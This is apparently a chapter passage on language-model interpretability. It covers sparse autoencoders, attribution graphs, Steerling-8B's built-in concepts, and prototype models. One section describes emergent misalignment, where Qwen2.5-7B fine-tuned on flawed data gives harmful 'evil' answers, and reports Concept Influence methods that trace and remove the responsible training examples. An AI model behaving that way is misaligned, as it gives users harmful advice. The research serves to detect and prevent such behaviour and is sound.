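Sparse autoencoders can divide a language model's representations into concepts, but they leave out some information that the model uses to make predictions. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder that had 16 million concept vectors. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

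An autoencoder at one layer also doesn't show how one concept leads to another. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in 2025 with attribution graphs. They trained a sparse substitute for parts of every layer, then traced how much each active concept contributed to later concepts and to the output. In an 18-layer model, the substitute's top token matched the original's for half of the test prompts. The graph for each prompt adds error terms to make up the difference, as a residual does.

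The researchers tested the graphs by changing concepts inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph included concepts for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with concepts for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. But they reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

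Simple methods can do better than sparse autoencoders at detecting a concept or making a model write about it. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025, tested this on two Gemma 2 models. The difference between the average representations of texts with and without a concept detected it better than sparse autoencoders did. Asking in the prompt was the best way to make a model write about a concept. These results are a reason not to trust a concept vector just because an autoencoder found it. But since prompting a model doesn't explain its predictions, they don't show that autoencoders are bad at explaining them.

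Steerling-8B has its concepts built in during training. Its developers made a library of over 33,000 named concepts and added a larger set of unnamed ones for the model to learn. Each logit is exactly the sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and a residual. The developers also measure how much of the logit comes from concepts:

concept share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

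The share of the logit that comes from concepts grew with the computation used in training. But this share includes concepts that have no name. If named concepts contribute 1, unnamed concepts 8 and the residual 1, the concept share is 90%, although only 10% of the logit comes from concepts with names a reader can understand. A separate figure for named concepts would be more useful.

The developers report that, on average across benchmarks, Steerling performs within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests that the concepts don't severely reduce performance, but the comparison can't show how much they affect it, because the models also differ in other ways.

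Changing a concept in Steerling can also have side effects. Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" lowered the logits of words about publishing, as intended, but raised those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because these words had negative weights on the vector. The developers solved this by lowering only the logits that the vector would have raised.

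### From a concept back to its training examples

A developer may want to know which training data taught a model a general behaviour, such as giving harmful advice. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, adapted influence functions for this purpose. Their version estimates a training example's effect on the activation of a concept vector instead of on the loss for one answer:

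influence of z on concept v = ∇(v · h(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here v · h(x) measures how strongly the concept is active for a test input x. The rest of the formula is the same as before, apart from sign conventions.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mistaken maths or harmful opinions. Fine-tuning on narrow data like this can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They ranked the training examples by their influence on an "evil" vector, removed the highest-ranked ones and fine-tuned again. Another language model then judged how evil the answers were. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

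A faster method ranks each training example by v · h(z), the activation of the concept on the example itself. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence, and neither figure includes the time needed to estimate the Hessian. It did well when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with harmful opinions, but sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. It can miss these mistakes because they don't look evil, even if training on them has a bad effect.

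On a real collection of conversations, however, the low-compute method did best. Fine-tuning on all the data raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the method ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, with the same score for following instructions. All these evil scores are very low, so the practical gain in safety may be small.

Kowal and colleagues also grouped training examples by the sparse autoencoder concepts active in them. One test prompt was about revenge, and the model's answer mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions picked out groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence picked out groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The Concept Influence groups are easier to connect with harmful behaviour, and removing data by these groups also changed the model's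 behaviour more.

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds the connection with training text into the model. Its PRISM models split each logit into contributions from a small number of prototypes and a residual. A prototype is a learned vector that training keeps close to the representations of real text. A user can see how much a prototype contributed and then read the training passages nearest to it. Accuracy falls slightly. A PRISM model with 760 million weights averaged 45.2% on seven standard tests, compared with 47.4% for an ordinary model.

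PRISM can also estimate the influence of training text quickly, because it stores a short record of the prototypes active at each position. On a model with 124 million weights, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a common way of approximating influence functions. But the estimate counts only effects that pass through the prototypes, so it omits what the earlier layers learned from a passage. Ley and colleagues found that the two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but they don't treat EK-FAC as ground truth, and agreement with it is weaker evidence than retraining would be.

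### What users can see

The explanations available to a user depend on what the developer has published:

| Published | Training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and data | All four kinds of search | Yes |
| Weights only | Only for data that users add in fine-tuning | Yes |
| Data only | Exact matching, word overlap, or another model's embeddings | No |
| Neither | No | No |

A user who has a model's weights but not its training data can still retrieve similar passages from a public collection, but can't assume that the model trained on them. The user can also train a sparse autoencoder on other text, although the concepts it finds may then depend on the text chosen, just as the concepts found in image models depended on the probe dataset.

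Even when everything is published, few users could afford to build an 87-terabyte index of gradients. The Allen Institute for AI runs OLMoTrace on its own website so that users don't have to search the data themselves. A company with a closed model could offer a similar service without releasing its data, but outsiders couldn't check whether the results were complete.
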